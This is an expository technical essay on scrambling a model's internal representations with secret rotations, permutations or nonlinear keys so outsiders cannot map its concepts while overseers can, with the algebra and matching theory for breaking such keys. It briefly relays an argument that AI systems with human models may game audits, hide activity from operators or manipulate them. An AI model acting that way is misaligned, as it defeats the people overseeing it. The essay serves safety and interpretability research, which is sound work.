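# Scrambling a model's representations to block concept mapping while keeping them readable to overseers

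## What is to be hidden, from whom, and what must stay readable

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Networks trained by different people on different data and for different tasks often arrange these lists in similar ways, so someone who knows what the numbers mean in one network can sometimes work out what they mean in another. A developer can try to prevent this by scrambling the arrangement, with a secret transformation or through training, so that others cannot tell which parts of it correspond to which human concepts but an authorised overseer can still read it.

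The idea matters in AI safety because it could help build a system that does technical work, such as designing materials, but has no model of human beings. The obvious first step is to keep text about people out of the training data. This may not be enough, because the system's representation of chemistry could resemble those of other models closely enough for an outsider, or the system itself, to relate its concepts to human ones.

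### The case for AI without human models

In their 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar (DeepMind) and Garrabrant (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) argued for more work on systems that don't use human models. By a human model they mean any model of what people want, approve of, think or do. Most safety research at the time deliberately built in such models, because human preferences are hard to write down but a system can learn them from examples.

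Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that human models make audits less reliable. Suppose an AI system designs the mass transit network of a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has no human model, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence of a good design, but if it has a detailed model of human approval, the design may look good because the system fitted it to the inspectors. They compare this to a student who prepares from past tests instead of the material, so that the higher the score, the less it shows about what the student knows.

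Bugs are the other main worry. A programming error might flip the sign of an objective, so that the system pursues the opposite of what its designers intended. This would be much worse if the objective refers to human wellbeing than if it refers to solving puzzles. A system that understands human psychology well can also more easily hide its activity from operators or manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". More speculatively, they add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and might contain agent-like parts with goals of their own, though they think these parts add little risk.

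They do not treat any of this as decisive. A system without models of humans is harder to use, since somebody still has to turn a vague aim into a well-specified task, and modelling people may be the best way to perform well on many tasks. Making a model readable can also work against keeping it ignorant of humans, because training that rewards it for satisfying the people who inspect its internals rewards information about those people too.

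Another of their difficulties is that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people carry some information about their human origins. For example, a collection of abstract puzzles reveals something about whoever set them. This difficulty is the reason to consider scrambling.

### A materials model and the people in its data

The running example is a hypothetical model that a laboratory trains to propose recipes for inorganic compounds. Its training data consist of crystal structures, starting ingredients, temperatures, heating times and outcomes, with no names or prose. Real chemical data show how many traces of people the model could still pick up.

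Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied metal oxides that chemists grow with the help of organic molecules called amines. The published record holds 5,010 such structures and 415 amines, but 70 of the amines (17%) account for 79% of the structures. To test whether the popular amines work better, the team ran 548 experiments under randomly chosen conditions. Seventeen of the 27 popular amines gave at least one good crystal, as did 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones. Popularity had no detectable link to success, so chemists' habits are the most likely explanation for the skew. Unpublished laboratory notebooks were skewed too. Three students had run 557 reactions over three years, almost all at pH 8, following an earlier published recipe.

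Models pick up these habits. Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, reviewed an effort to extract tens of thousands of recipes from scientific papers and train models on them, and concluded that the models largely capture how chemists think about synthesis. A predicted heating time of 24 hours may reflect the convenience of leaving an oven on overnight more than the needs of the reaction. For one well-known superconductor, 80% of the recipes start from barium carbonate, although barium peroxide yields the product in 25 minutes. Sun and David also take a round temperature such as 900 °C as a sign that an early attempt worked, and one such as 835 °C as a sign of long trial and error.

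The traces can point to individuals. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a classifier to pick the author behind a molecule from 1,815 candidates, using only the molecule's structure. The correct author was among its top five guesses 60% of the time, compared with 0.15% for guessing by how often each author appears. They then predicted whether molecules act on particular proteins, using only the guessed authors and the identity of the protein. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.652, while those of a comparable model given the molecular structure scored 0.656. These were drug-type molecules, so the figures do not carry over directly to inorganic materials.

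A system can store "24 hours is common" as a fact about ovens without any notion of people who go home in the evening, so none of this amounts to a human model. But a dataset that nobody would describe as being about people still contains information that a system could use to build one.

### Representations, concepts and probes

Inside the materials model, each layer might hold a few thousand numbers for each compound. These numbers act as coordinates, so each compound is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and compounds that the model processes similarly lie close together. In a model with only two numbers per compound, barium carbonate might be at (3, 1). Such a list of coordinates is called a vector or an embedding, though some authors use "embedding" only for the vector of a single item, such as a word or a molecule, before the network has processed it in context.

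Concepts are often represented as directions in this space. In the standard example, retold in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is nearly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one direction represents the change from male to female. In the materials model, the same step might lead from each oxide to the matching sulphide.

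Not every concept is a single direction. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, and one large model represents the periodic table as a spiral. A concept can also be a region. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that networks apply thresholds to their activations, which divide directions into separate intervals. For example, "survives above 1,000 °C" could be everything beyond a certain point along a stability direction. Directions that work on one set of examples also don't always work on another. A well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of analogies of the king-and-queen type on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

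To check whether a representation contains a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the vector. They would train a probe for oxygen content on vectors of compounds whose oxygen content is known. The results depend heavily on which properties researchers choose to test for. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, where probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% at one of the middle layers, which shows that the representation did contain the state of the board, but in terms of player rather than color.

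That result matters for concept mapping, the task of identifying which directions or vectors in a model correspond to which human concepts. A failed probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent or well hidden, because the mapper may have defined the concept in terms that don't match the model's representation. An overseer can make that mistake as easily as an attacker.

### Keys and paired examples

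A key is a secret transformation of the representations that its holder can undo. A rotation key rotates the whole space. In the two-number model, a quarter turn moves barium carbonate from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). A probe that reads oxygen content from the first coordinate would return 3 before the turn and −1 after it, which is useless. The key holder can rotate the probe too, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and get 3 again.

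*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule for adjusting linear probes when a model's representations are transformed. If an invertible matrix *A* sends each vector *h* to *Ah*, a linear probe *w* must be replaced by the inverse transpose of *A* times *w* to give exactly the same readings. For a rotation, the inverse transpose is *A* itself, so the same rotation applies to the probes and the vectors. An overseer with the key can therefore convert every linear probe without retraining it. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses a secret rotation of this kind to let a client run a language model on someone else's server without sending the original vectors.

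A permutation key only changes the order of items. *DeepInvert* (2026) describes one scheme that shuffles the ID numbers of all the words in a model's vocabulary and reorders the table of their embeddings to match. The row that used to hold "barium" might now hold "copper", and only the client has the list that restores the original order.

These keys are meant to stop the unkeyed mapper, anyone who attempts concept mapping without the key. The easiest way around a key is to use paired examples, items whose vectors the mapper has in both the plain and the scrambled space. In two dimensions, one pair is enough. Someone who learns that (3, 1) became (−1, 3) can see that the key was a quarter turn. Real models have far more dimensions and require more pairs. Overseers can also use paired examples instead of a key, so any list of pairs needs as much protection as the key would. Blind alignment,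 which means mapping one space onto another without any pairs, is harder, though researchers have done it with some models trained separately.

### Why similar models cut both ways

Blind alignment depends on two models already having similar structure, and scientific models seem to have it. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) gave 59 models the same molecules, materials and proteins and compared which items each model placed close together. Models that take molecules as text strings had notably similar representations to models that take three-dimensional atomic coordinates. Models that predicted energies more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model in the set. General language models, given molecules as strings, aligned strongly with the specialised string-based models.

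This helps an overseer, because a method for reading one model may also work on the next, and a well-understood model can help interpret an unfamiliar one. An outsider can use the same approach. A language model that represents molecules much as the materials model does also represents chemists, deadlines and laboratories, and a mapper might be able to start from the shared chemistry and look for the rest. Whether the restricted model could make the connection itself is a separate question, because it has access to its own activations but not necessarily to another model's.

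It is uncertain how far this foothold extends. Edamadaka and colleagues compared representations of matter, not concepts about people. For structures far from the training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that held little information, so a high similarity score there reflects a shared weakness. The team also found that training data shaped the representations more than architecture did. A model trained on unusual data might therefore be harder to match, but the materials model would still have to learn the same chemistry as other models to be useful.

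### Four requirements

A scrambled model would have to meet four requirements together. For the materials model they come to this:

1. The model stays competent at its task. Its recipes succeed about as often as those of an ordinary model with the same training data.
2. The overseer can decode it. With the key or with paired examples, the overseer can find the direction for, say, toxicity and read it accurately.
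3. An outsider without the key cannot map it. Someone with a large stock of its activations, and other models to compare them with, still cannot tell which direction is toxicity.
4. The model itself cannot relate its concepts to human ones. Nothing in its own processing leads from the cluster of 24-hour recipes to the idea of a person who sleeps at night.

Each of these requirements is easy to meet on its own, but meeting them all at once is difficult. An ordinary model is competent, and its overseer can probe it. A model that outputs random noise is safe from outsiders and from itself, but it is useless.

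There are three candidate measures. Keys leave the information in place but hide how to read it. Similarity penalties are terms added in training that penalize a model when its representations resemble those of a reference model, in the hope that training will produce a different arrangement. Removal of information aims to delete the human traces, for example by training the materials model until a probe can no longer predict which laboratory a recipe came from.

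No published study seems to test all four requirements on one model. The evidence comes from work with other purposes, chiefly data privacy and the comparison of networks. Among the privacy papers, *OSNIP* (2026) has a client scramble its inputs with a private key. Training aims to keep the predictions of the server's model nearly unchanged while making the scrambled vectors point in directions unrelated to the originals, which covers competence and protection from outsiders. *Adapter Shield* (2025) adds authorised reading for image embeddings. The correct password recovers the original embedding, and training discourages recovery with a wrong one. The adversary in both papers is a person or server trying to obtain the user's data. Neither design considers whether the network doing the computing might work out what its own vectors mean, so the fourth requirement has the least direct evidence.

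## What a secret rotation or permutation leaves unchanged

A rotation key makes every existing probe of the materials model useless, but it leaves much of the model's arrangement of compounds intact, and exactly how much can be derived algebraically.

Write the model's representations as a table *X*, with one row for each compound and one column for each coordinate. A rotation key is an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which means that *QQ*ᵀ = *I*. Here *Q*ᵀ is *Q* with its rows and columns exchanged, and *I* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The key turns *X* into *XQ*. Now take the Gram matrix *XX*ᵀ, the table of inner products between all pairs of compounds, where the inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For the scrambled vectors it is

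(*XQ*)(*XQ*)ᵀ = *XQQ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ

so the key cancels out. Call this matrix *G*. Its diagonal holds the squared length of each vector. The squared distance between compounds *i* and *j* is *G*ᵢᵢ + *G*ⱼⱼ − 2*G*ᵢⱼ, and the cosine of the angle between them is *G*ᵢⱼ divided by the product of their lengths. A rotation therefore changes no length, distance or angle, and every compound keeps its nearest neighbours.

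A permutation key that reorders the coordinates is a special case of an orthogonal key, because any matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere is orthogonal. If the key instead reorders the rows that represent the compounds, so that an outsider no longer knows which compound is which, the Gram matrix has the same entries in a different order.

Conversely, if two sets of vectors have the same Gram matrix, some orthogonal matrix maps one set exactly onto the other, a fact used in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (Even, Ganassali and colleagues, 2024). The Gram matrix therefore records everything about the arrangement except its orientation, which is the only thing a rotation key hides.

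### Three points, turned and relabelled

Suppose the two-number model places three compounds at A = (3, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−2, −1). The developer rotates them a quarter turn, to (0, 3), (−1, 0) and (1, −2), then removes the names and shuffles the order. An outsider sees item 1 at (1, −2), item 2 at (0, 3) and item 3 at (−1, 0). The outsider also has the three original points, perhaps from another model that represents these compounds the same way, and compares the distances between points in one set with those in the other.

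| Distance | Original pair | Scrambled pair |
|---|---|---|
| √10 ≈ 3.16 | A and B | 2 and 3 |
| √26 ≈ 5.10 | A and C | 1 and 2 |
| √8 ≈ 2.83 | B and C | 1 and 3 |

Item 1 is √26 from one neighbour and √8 from the other. Only C has those distances, so item 1 is C. By the same reasoning, item 2 is A and item 3 is B, so the outsider identified all three without the key or any paired examples.

Here the lengths alone (3, 1 and √5) would have been enough. Matching by length also works on real language models. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, it identified nearly all words when the client left the published embedding table unchanged.

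### Recovering the key from known pairs

Once the outsider knows which scrambled vector matches which original, they can recover the key with Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to another. If *X* holds the original vectors and *Y* the scrambled ones in the same order, the method applies a singular value decomposition to *X*ᵀ*Y*, splitting it into a rotation *U*, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation *V*ᵀ. Leaving out the stretch gives the rotation *Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

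For A and B, the matrix *X*ᵀ*Y* has rows (0, 9) and (−1, 0). Its stretches are 9 and 1, and setting both to 1 gives the quarter turn, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The quarter turn sends A to (0, 3), B to (−1, 0) and C to (1, −2), even though C wasn't used in the calculation.

If the key were known to be a rotation, A alone would be enough to identify it, but orthogonal matrices also include reflections. Swapping the two coordinates, for example, would also send A to (0, 3). B is needed to rule out the swap, which would send B to (1, 0). In general, recovering any orthogonal key exactly takes as many independent pairs as there are dimensions, or a few thousand for a model with a few thousand dimensions. The mapper can then convert probes just as the key holder does.

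### Matching without pairs

Without known pairs, the mapper has to find both the rotation and the correct matching of items. Procrustes alignment gives the rotation if the matching is known, and standard algorithms find the best one-to-one matching if the rotation is known, in time that grows with the cube of the number of items. The Ping-Pong algorithm of Even and colleagues alternates between these two steps.

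The result depends heavily on the starting guess. Suppose a mapper applies this method to the three points and first guesses that there was no rotation. The best matching is then A with item 1, B with item 2 and C with item 3, and all three pairs are wrong. The rotation that best fits these pairs is about 41 degrees in the wrong direction. After that rotation, the same pairs are still the best matching, so the method stops with the wrong answer.

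To avoid such traps, Even and colleagues start by looking for the reordering of one Gram matrix that makes it most like the other. They allow fractional matches at this stage, so an item could be matched 60% to A and 40% to C, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Rotations don't change a Gram matrix, so the starting point does not depend on the key.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, leave the rotation out of the matching altogether. Their method compares a table of distances *C* from one space with a table *C*′ from the other. It looks for a table of matches Γ, where Γᵢⱼ is the share of item *i* that goes to item *j*, with the lowest total cost

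Σ (*C*ᵢₖ − *C*′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

summed over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. In words, if *i* matches *j* and *k* matches *l*, the distance from *i* to *k* should equal the distance from *j* to *l*. The correct matching of the three points costs nothing. A matching that sends A and B to items 1 and 2 pays for the difference between 3.16 and 5.10, which is about 3.8 when squared. With word vectors, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola got better results from cosines than from distances, and a rotation preserves both. For large vocabularies they match a subset of the words this way and then use Procrustes alignment to map the rest.

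A rotation key does not hinder this method, because the method's input tables are the same with or without the key. Any difficulty comes from the missing names and from real differences between the two models.

Separately trained models also tend to differ in orientation, even without a secret key. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a network's initial random weights favour no direction, training it on rotated activations produces the same range of outcomes as training it on the originals. A method that can align independently trained models must therefore already handle unknown rotations, so a secret rotation adds no new difficulty.

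### A similarity score that ignores rotation

The same invariance underlies centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similar two representations are. Take two tables *X* and *Y* with the same items in the same order, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ⟨*XX*ᵀ, *YY*ᵀ⟩ / (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ ‖*YY*ᵀ‖)

The numerator multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry and sums the products. Each factor in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one matrix's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1.

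Replacing *Y* with *YQ* leaves *YY*ᵀ unchanged, so the CKA score stays the same. Doubling every number in *Y* multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, which also leaves the score the same. Kornblith and colleagues wanted both properties because they thought neither change meaningfully affects what a network has learned. For the same reason, *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses CKA to compare models before and after making them forget a class of images.

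The score does depend on the order of the rows. The three points and their rotated copies score exactly 1 when the rows correspond, but the score drops to about 0.44 if the outsider leaves the scrambled items in the order 1, 2, 3. Only the correct order scores 1, so a mapper could find it by trying all six.

A rotation key therefore cannot lower a model's CKA score with any reference model. Only changing the distances or angles between items can lower it.

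### Keys that stretch as well as turn

A stronger key would be any invertible matrix *M*, which can stretch the space as well as turn it. If the key doubles the first coordinate, A moves to (6, 0) and C to (−4, −1), while B does not move. The distances between the points become √37, √101 and √20, so comparing them with the original distances no longer works.

However, linear relations between the vectors survive. In the original space, 2A + 3B + 3C = 0, and the same equation holds after the stretch or any other linear key. An outsider can recover the coefficients 2, 3 and 3 from the three scrambled vectors. The coefficient 2 identifies A, but B and C share the coefficient 3. No calculation on these three vectors could tell B and C apart, because there is an invertible matrix that swaps them and leaves A in place.

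With more items, the mapper can use whitening, a linear transformation that gives every coordinate a variance of 1 and removes all correlations between coordinates. Let *Z* be the whitened version of the original table and *Z*′ the whitened version of the scrambled one, each with *n* rows. Whitening and the key are all linear and invertible, so *Z*′ = *ZR* for some matrix *R*. After whitening, *Z*ᵀ*Z* and *Z*′ᵀ*Z*′ both equal *nI*. Therefore

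*nI* = *Z*′ᵀ*Z*′ = *R*ᵀ*Z*ᵀ*ZR* = *nR*ᵀ*R*

and so *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*, which makes *R* orthogonal. Whitening has reduced the stronger key to a rotation key, and the mapper can use all the earlier methods on the whitened vectors.

Whitening deprives the mapper of a useful clue, the relative sizes of the directions, which Kornblith and colleagues found to be fairly consistent between networks. The method also needs more items than dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many dimensions as items, and the vectors are linearly independent, then every measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value for all representations. In that case, some linear key could turn any arrangement into any other. An outsider with 3,000 vectors from a 4,000-dimensional model would therefore learn nothing from their positions, but could learn a lot from 100,000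 vectors.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for natural axes in the whitened data by searching for the rotation that makes each coordinate's distribution as different as possible from a bell curve. A mixture of several independent quantities tends to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do, so the least bell-shaped directions are likely to be the unmixed ones. Because the search covers all rotations, the leftover matrix *R* makes no difference. If the search finds the best solution, it gives the same axes with or without the key, apart from their order and sign. ICA can't find these axes if the data follow a bell curve in every direction, because such data look the same from all sides once whitened.

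*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) ran ICA separately on word embeddings for seven languages, with 50,000 words and 300 dimensions in each. It found very similar axes in all seven, including ones for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. A few axes were enough to describe most words. "Ferrari" was high on an axis for cars and another for Italian things. The paper also found shared axes between these word embeddings and a language model, and between word embeddings and several image models. Axes from principal component analysis, which considers only variance, matched less well.

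This is a bad sign for linear keys. Yamagiwa and colleagues' results show that languages share common axes, but they used translated words to match those axes between languages. A mapper without translations would still have to pair them up.

### Nonlinear keys

A key can also be nonlinear. For example, it could add the square of the first coordinate to the second, turning (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, *y* + *x*²). The holder can undo this by subtracting the square. A moves to (3, 9) and C to (−2, 3), so 2A + 3B + 3C becomes (0, 30) instead of zero. This key doesn't preserve even linear relations, and whitening no longer reduces it to a rotation.

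This key also makes more work for the overseer, who has to undo it on each vector before applying a linear probe for toxicity. Rotating the probe isn't enough, because the key curves the flat boundary between toxic and harmless compounds. A smooth key like this one still keeps very similar compounds fairly close together, so a mapper could try to work from small neighbourhoods.

Encrypting each vector would also destroy the neighbourhoods. If equal vectors always had equal encryptions, an outsider could tell only which vectors were identical and how often each occurred. But an ordinary network couldn't do useful work on encrypted vectors, because its layers multiply and add coordinates. Some cryptographic methods allow computation on encrypted data, but *Privacy from Symmetry* rejects them as far too slow for large language models.

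### Hiding a rotation inside a working network

So far the key has only acted on vectors copied out of the model. To make the model run on scrambled vectors, the developer must also change its weights.

Treat each vector as a column *x*, and suppose a layer multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*. The scrambled input is *Ux*, where *U* is a secret rotation, and the output should be *Wx* under a second secret rotation *O*. The developer replaces *W* with *OWU*ᵀ, because

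(*OWU*ᵀ)(*Ux*) = *OW*(*U*ᵀ*U*)*x* = *O*(*Wx*)

The new matrix undoes the input's rotation, applies the original matrix and then rotates the output. For example, a layer that doubles the first coordinate turns (3, 1) into (6, 1). After a quarter turn, the input is (−1, 3). If the developer leaves the output unrotated, the new weight matrix has rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0), and it turns (−1, 3) into (6, 1) as before.

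The scrambled network therefore computes the same function as the original in a different basis. It stays as competent as the original, but it is also no more restricted, because a rotation key affects only outsiders who read the activations. If the original materials model could get from a cluster of 24-hour recipes to the idea of people who sleep at night, the scrambled model can do so in the same number of steps.

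Real networks also contain operations that depend on the individual coordinates, and most rotations change the results of these operations, even after the rotation is undone. For example, one common nonlinearity replaces every negative number with zero. It leaves (3, 1) unchanged, but if that vector is first rotated to (−1, 3), the nonlinearity produces (0, 3), which rotates back to (3, 0) instead of (3, 1). A permutation avoids this problem because the nonlinearity applies the same rule to every number, regardless of its position in the list.

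Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, offer a way around this. Each block of a transformer reads from a running vector called the residual stream, processes what it reads, and adds the result back. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a developer can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. The embedding table applies the rotation at the start, each block's input matrix removes it, each output matrix restores it, and the final matrix removes it at the end. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rotation is already gone when the nonlinearity acts. All the blocks add to one stream, so every matrix that reads from or writes to it has to use the same rotation, a condition that *ARO* (2026) also derives. *SliceGPT* and *QuaRot* (2024) put the technique to other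 practical uses, the first to cut out parts of large models and the second to store models at lower numerical precision.

The rotation leaves the activations between a block's input matrix and its output matrix unchanged, so anyone who can observe them can read them with the old probes. *Privacy from Symmetry* scrambles these activations too, using additional keys: a permutation around the nonlinearity, and separate rotations within each attention head, the part of a block that moves information between words. Many recent models encode a word's position by turning pairs of coordinates in these heads. A secret rotation there has to be compatible with those turns, so the design limits it to one angle per pair. Attention scores, which determine how much each word draws on the others, are inner products, so they remain visible whatever the rotation. An observer can also see lengths, distances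 and repeated words.

Normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady scale, imposes further limits. RMSNorm, one form of it, divides each vector by a measure of its length. Rotation doesn't change length, so rotating before or after this division gives the same result. But most models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, and there the order does matter. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the factors into the next weight matrix, while *Privacy from Symmetry* replaces them with a single factor and retrains the model briefly. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) and the rotated (−1, 3) into (−2, 2), which is twice as long as (1, −1) and so can't be a rotation of it. Moving the subtraction into the preceding weight matrix solves this.

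There is no similar fix for keys that stretch the space, because stretching changes the lengths of different vectors by different amounts, so dividing by length no longer gives matching results. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) has to restrict its analysis to orthogonal matrices for this reason. The keys that fit inside a standard transformer therefore leave every distance unchanged. A developer could apply a stretching key to activations after they leave the network, but running the network on stretched vectors would require different normalisation.

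### The search for a match

A full table of distances between items identifies every item in an exact rotated copy, unless the arrangement has symmetries. The mapper can often find the match easily by sorting each item's distances and looking for the same list in the other space.

Two separately trained models agree only approximately, so their lists won't be identical and the mapper has to search for the best overall fit. This is a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. NP-hardness gives a developer little reassurance, because it concerns the hardest cases and typical ones may be much easier. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method had no guarantee of finding the best match, but it did about as well as the leading methods of the time on standard word-translation tests.

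There are also few guarantees that matching will succeed. Even and colleagues prove that one round of their algorithm recovers most of the correct matches when the points are random and the noise is very small, but they could not prove that further rounds bring it closer to the answer. So the algebra establishes what a rotation key fails to remove, but not whether a mapper would match the materials model with a language model that has learned some of the same chemistry.

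## How different two representations must be to defeat blind matching

Statisticians have worked out how closely two sets of vectors must agree before a mapper can match them. Their theorems are about random data, so they suggest roughly how different two representations must be to prevent matching, but they don't guarantee security.

### Two noisy copies

The standard setup is called Procrustes matching. It starts with *n* items, each with a vector of *d* numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with variance 1. A second set is a rotated, noisy and shuffled copy of the first. If item *i* ends up in position *j*, its new vector is

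*y*ⱼ = ρ*Qx*ᵢ + √(1 − ρ²) *z*ⱼ

where *Q* is an unknown rotation and *z*ⱼ is fresh random noise. The mapper sees both sets and has to work out which item went where.

The number ρ measures how much the two sets have in common. The second set is an exact rotated copy of the first at ρ = 1 and pure noise at ρ = 0, and ρ² is the share of its variance that comes from the original. Suppose ρ is 0.8, so 64% of the variance is shared, and *Q* is a quarter turn. Compound A at (3, 0) first moves to (0, 3), then shrinks to (0, 2.4). The noise is scaled by 0.6, so noise of (1, −0.5) adds (0.6, −0.3), and A ends up at (0.6, 2.1). When there are many more items than dimensions, ρ² is also roughly the CKA score of the two sets.

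### Matching without the rotation

*High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* (Niu, Schramm and Xu, 2026) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, finds every correct match once ρ² exceeds about 0.58 (ρ above 0.76). It runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of items.

Because the rotation is unknown, a single coordinate in one space has no correlation with any particular coordinate in the other. Inner products between compounds are still correlated across the two spaces, with correlation ρ², and the algorithm combines many of them. Roughly, it takes a tree (a branching diagram with no loops) and puts one compound at the root and others at the remaining nodes. It multiplies the inner products along the links, then sums the results over all placements of the other compounds, which gives one number for the root compound.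 Repeating this with many different trees gives each compound a long list of numbers, and the algorithm matches compounds whose lists are similar.

The figure of 0.58 is the value of ρ² at which two effects balance. Each link in a tree multiplies the correlation between the two spaces by ρ², so a tree with *k* links has a correlation of about ρ²ᵏ and contributes evidence equal to its square, ρ⁴ᵏ. The number of different trees with *k* links grows roughly as (1/0.338)ᵏ. The combined evidence therefore grows roughly as (ρ⁴/0.338)ᵏ, and larger trees help only if ρ⁴ is above 0.338, or ρ² is above √0.338 ≈ 0.58.

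With unlimited computing power, a mapper could try every ordering of the items and keep the one that makes the two Gram matrices most alike. Niu and colleagues prove that this works once ρ² is above some constant times the larger of log *n*/*d* and √(log *n*/*n*), where log is the natural logarithm. For 10,000 items (*n*) and 768 dimensions (*d*), these two quantities are 0.012 and 0.030, so matching is possible in principle from a ρ² of around 0.03 if the constant is ignored. But trying every ordering is infeasible in practice, because the number of orderings of 10,000 items has more than 35,000 digits.

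These are large improvements on earlier results. Previous work by Even and colleagues showed that matching is possible in principle when the noise shrinks towards zero. Their guarantee covers at most a fraction 1 − 60σ² of the items, where σ is the size of the noise relative to the signal, so it covers no items unless ρ² is above about 0.98. Their efficient method required still smaller noise, below a negative power of *n*.

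The 0.58 figure is also only the limit of one algorithm. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I*, studied a closely related model in which the mapper is given only whether each inner product is above a threshold, not its value. They prove that exact matching is possible in polynomial time at any fixed ρ above zero. Their algorithm picks *K* items and tries every possible guess for their partners. The guessed pairs serve as labels on the diagrams it counts, which multiplies the number of distinct diagrams by *K* at each step, so a large enough *K* can make up for any fixed loss of correlation.

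Trying all the guesses takes about *n*ᴷ⁺² steps, and the conditions in the proof imply that *K* is above 400/ρ⁸, or 6,400 when ρ² is 0.5. A more optimistic calculation in the same paper suggests that 17 pairs could be enough if the observed links have a correlation of 0.5, but for 10,000 items that would still take around 10⁷⁶ steps. If the mapper already knows the *K* pairs, it can skip the guessing and needs only about *n*³ steps. A leaked list of paired examples would therefore remove most of the difficulty, even if it were too short or too noisy to reveal the rotation directly.

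Huang and colleagues also found evidence that weak similarity makes the problem hard for any efficient method. They studied tests built from polynomials, which theorists often use as a stand-in for efficient algorithms. When there are many dimensions, a polynomial can detect that two sets are related only if its degree grows at least as fast as 1/ρ². This suggests that the computation required rises steadily as the models become less alike, with no sharp threshold beyond which a model is safe.

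### What knowing the rotation saves

An overseer who knows *Q* only has to pair the *n* items, which takes about *n*³ steps. For 10,000 items that is around 10¹² steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

*Sharp Statistical Thresholds for Attributed Gaussian Graph Matching* (Ahmad Yarandi and Ganassali, 2026) gives exact limits for this easier task. Matching every item requires ρ²*d*/(1 − ρ²) to be above 4 log *n*, and matching nearly all of them requires it to be above 2 log *n*. Below 2 log *n*, no method can match any fixed fraction of the items. With 10,000 items (*n*) and 768 dimensions (*d*), ρ² must be above about 0.046 to match every item and about 0.023 to match nearly all.

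*Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (2019) puts the minimum for exact matching at about 2 log *n* units of information shared between an item's two vectors, which is twice the amount needed to pick one item out of *n*.

An outsider can't do better than someone who also knows the rotation, so the true limit for exact matching without the rotation must be at least 0.046. The constant left out of the 0.03 figure therefore matters.

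| Mapper (10,000 items, 768 dimensions) | ρ² needed | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rotation, matches nearly all items | 0.023 | about *n*³ |
| Knows the rotation, matches every item | 0.046 | about *n*³ |
| Doesn't know it, has unlimited computing power | 0.03 times an unknown constant | tries all orderings |
| Doesn't know it, counts trees (Niu and colleagues) | 0.58 | a fixed power of *n* |
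| Doesn't know it, guesses pairs (Huang and colleagues) | any fixed value above 0 | about *n*ᴷ⁺², with a very large *K* |

A key could work if the correlation between the two models is high enough for the overseer to match concepts but below the outsider's limit. If the materials model and the language model had a ρ² of 0.3, the overseer could easily match all 10,000 compounds. An outsider would have enough information to do the same if the unknown constant is not too large, but would have no practical method that is proven to work.

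However, the comparison overstates the value of a secret key. In these theorems *Q* also includes the accidental difference in orientation between separately trained models, which the key doesn't remove. To find that difference, the overseer needs paired examples, which the developer can make by running known compounds through both models. Much of the overseer's advantage therefore comes from knowing which vector belongs to which compound. Outsiders have the same advantage if they can also run compounds of their choice through the scrambled model.

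The gap also depends on the number of dimensions. In *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) considered sets in which *d* is far smaller than log *n*, which means only a few dimensions for 10,000 items. In such sets, matching fails at essentially the same noise level whether or not the mapper knows the rotation, so a rotation key adds no statistical protection. Matching is difficult in both cases because the points are crowded. In two dimensions, matching most of 10,000 items requires noise well under a hundredth of the spread of the data, because otherwise an item's noisy copy may land closer to one of its neighbours than to the original.

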